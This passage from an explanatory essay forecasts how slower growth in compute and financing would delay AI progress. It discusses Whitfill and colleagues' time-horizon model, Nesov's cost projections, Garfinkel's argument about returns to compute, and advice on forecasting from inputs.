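Developers also have substitutes for human text. Video could supply 10^15 to 10^16 tokens, though each carries much less meaning than a text token. Models can generate training material in mathematics and programming, where a program can check it, but in subjects without such checks their errors may build up from one generation of models to the next. A shortage of human text would therefore slow pretraining but not stop progress, which would shift further towards the subjects in which AI is already strongest.

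### A forecast of what a slowdown would do

How much a compute slowdown would delay new abilities depends on whether better methods would slow down too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they would. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is METR's time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of methods and E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much research speeds up with more experiments, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The second equation has no term for researchers, so only experiments limit the discovery of new methods. In the long run, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. This ratio plays the same role as r in the model of research effort.

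Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model implies that F is a power law. With γ as its exponent,

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Everything before the last term is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so a drop from fivefold to twofold growth in compute lowers the rate by 57% and lengthens the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to 16. Compute affects progress in two ways in this model, because a company with fewer new chips trains smaller models and also makes fewer discoveries.

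Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose developers had trained different sizes with the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for how the developers had balanced model size and data. On that slope, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. They acknowledge that the evidence is limited. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the largest models fell slightly below the line.

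Their main scenario uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assume the rate for 2029 to 2030 continues afterwards. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the work towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth drops from fivefold to twofold, a milestone one year away at the old pace slips by 1.3 years, and one three years away slips by four.

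They also tested two of their assumptions. When they added human researchers to the second equation, halving compute growth still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% before. When they let the returns to training compute decline as models grow, which fitted the data slightly better, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

Time horizons grew faster in 2026 than the model predicted. In its data, OpenAI's compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, so with fourfold growth in OpenAI's compute, time horizons should have doubled about every six months. The latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. Something other than compute growth must have raised the pace, which means the term that the model treated as constant changed.

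The forecast dates therefore look too late, although the mechanism may still be right. In November 2026, METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week, more than a year ahead of the trend of doubling every seven months. A working month is only two doublings away, so models would reach it in the second half of 2029 even if each doubling took 16 months.

The model's main weakness is its treatment of research labour. It assumes that AI researchers cannot keep improving methods on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance that a shortage of compute would not stop them. The table shows how much the forecasts depend on whether it would. It assumes that methods now improve tenfold a year, that compute grows fivefold, and that together they produce the current 14 ECI points.

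| Compute growth per year | ECI points a year if methods slow in proportion | ECI points a year if methods keep improving tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 14 | 14 |
| 3-fold | 9.6 | 12.2 |
| 2-fold | 6.0 | 10.7 |
| 1.5-fold | 3.5 | 9.7 |

With twofold growth, progress that used to take a year takes 2.3 years in the middle column and 1.3 years in the last. The true figure is probably between these, because researchers need compute to test ideas but don't use all of it equally well. One person who replied to Nesov estimated that if companies stopped adding both chips and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow to half its pace, partly because companies would learn to use what they had more carefully. Whitfill and colleagues assume a much faster adjustment, within months.

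### When financing stops growing

Nesov's own forecast is based on cost. The raw computing power of a frontier training system grew about 160-fold in the four years from GPT-4's system to the one OpenAI planned for 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Nesov attributes about 1.4-fold a year to cheaper computing and the rest to larger budgets. If this trend continued, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably could not happen without a transformative commercial success.

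When budgets stop growing, hardware improvements alone increase training compute, by 1.4-fold a year. Training systems were on course to grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At the slower rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

A commenter thought this overestimated the slowdown, because factories would continue to expand and chip designers would have to accept lower profits. Compute might then still grow about 1.56-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. Nesov replied that cutting out the profit would save less than three years, and only once.

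Revenue has grown enough since 2025 to make the $140 billion system look affordable, at about an eighth of the hyperscalers' expected spending in 2028. The $770 billion system would take nearly two-thirds of their expected spending in 2030, so Nesov's limit still seems about right. But his forecast covers only raw compute. In the last column of the ECI table, growth of 1.5-fold a year still leaves more than two-thirds of the present pace.

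### What faster input growth says about returns

Ben Garfinkel made a more general point in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post for the research group AI Impacts that he revised in 2019. Many readers had taken OpenAI's finding that training compute was growing more than tenfold a year as a sign that very capable systems were near. Garfinkel argued that it could equally suggest they were further away, because past progress had taken much more compute than people thought, which meant that the returns on compute were lower. Such fast growth was also less likely to last.

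Suppose an observer believed that compute was doubling every year and then learned that it was growing tenfold. Each year's progress would have taken one order of magnitude of compute rather than 0.3, so the return on each tenfold increase would be less than a third of what the observer had believed. Garfinkel noted that people in other fields usually reason this way. For example, when spending on drug research rises sharply but the number of new drugs stays level, people don't expect a boom in medicine.

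He allowed for one exception. If reaching some threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, were enough for very capable AI, faster growth would bring the date closer, whatever the returns so far. He doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for such a threshold.

Garfinkel was right that the growth in compute would not last. He also expected people to be underwhelmed by AI's progress when the slowdown arrived, but they were not, because better methods and new uses of compute raised the returns.

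Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models each took less than 10^26 operations to train, so recent progress needed smaller training runs than the fivefold trend suggests. The returns on training compute were therefore higher than they seemed. But companies also use large amounts of compute for experiments, so progress might still slow if there were a general shortage of chips.

### Forecasting from inputs

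A trend line against dates implicitly assumes that every input will keep growing as before. Estimating how much capability rises for each tenfold increase in inputs, then forecasting the inputs separately, is safer. A forecaster who expects compute growth to fall to threefold in 2028 can then take a figure between 9.6 and 12.2 ECI points a year from the table, whereas a line against dates would still give 14. The inputs should include compute for experiments and for long reasoning, because counting only training runs would have missed much of what happened after 2024. The line against dates is still useful as a check because companies disclose so little about their inputs.

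When a new method appears, the first results show a jump, but a forecaster can't yet tell whether the yearly rate of progress has changed. Suppose an index that had been rising 6 points a year gains 21 in the year a new method arrives. Extending that year's gain for four more years adds 84 points, while treating the extra 15 points as a one-off and returning to 6 a year adds 24. The second figure is the better starting point, because one jump isn't evidence that another will follow.

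The assumed slope can also be too low. After reasoning models appeared, the ECI rose by 14 points a year, or 56 points over four years at that rate. Forecasters should therefore revise the slope as soon as several successive models built with a new method have been released. Cotra did so too late in her forecast for 2026.

Forecast ranges should be wider when a trend depends on one input, because when there are several independent inputs, a surplus in one may offset a shortfall in another. The same investors pay for AI's chips, power, experiments and purchased data, so a loss of confidence would slow them all at once. Compute growth of between 1.5-fold and fivefold a year would compound to between fivefold and 625-fold over four years. If progress in methods slows in proportion, the ECI would gain between 14 and 56 points.

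Bengio and colleagues take a similarly broad view. They present four scenarios by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and consider all four plausible. A range based only on compute would leave out acceleration, which would come mainly from AI's contribution to research.
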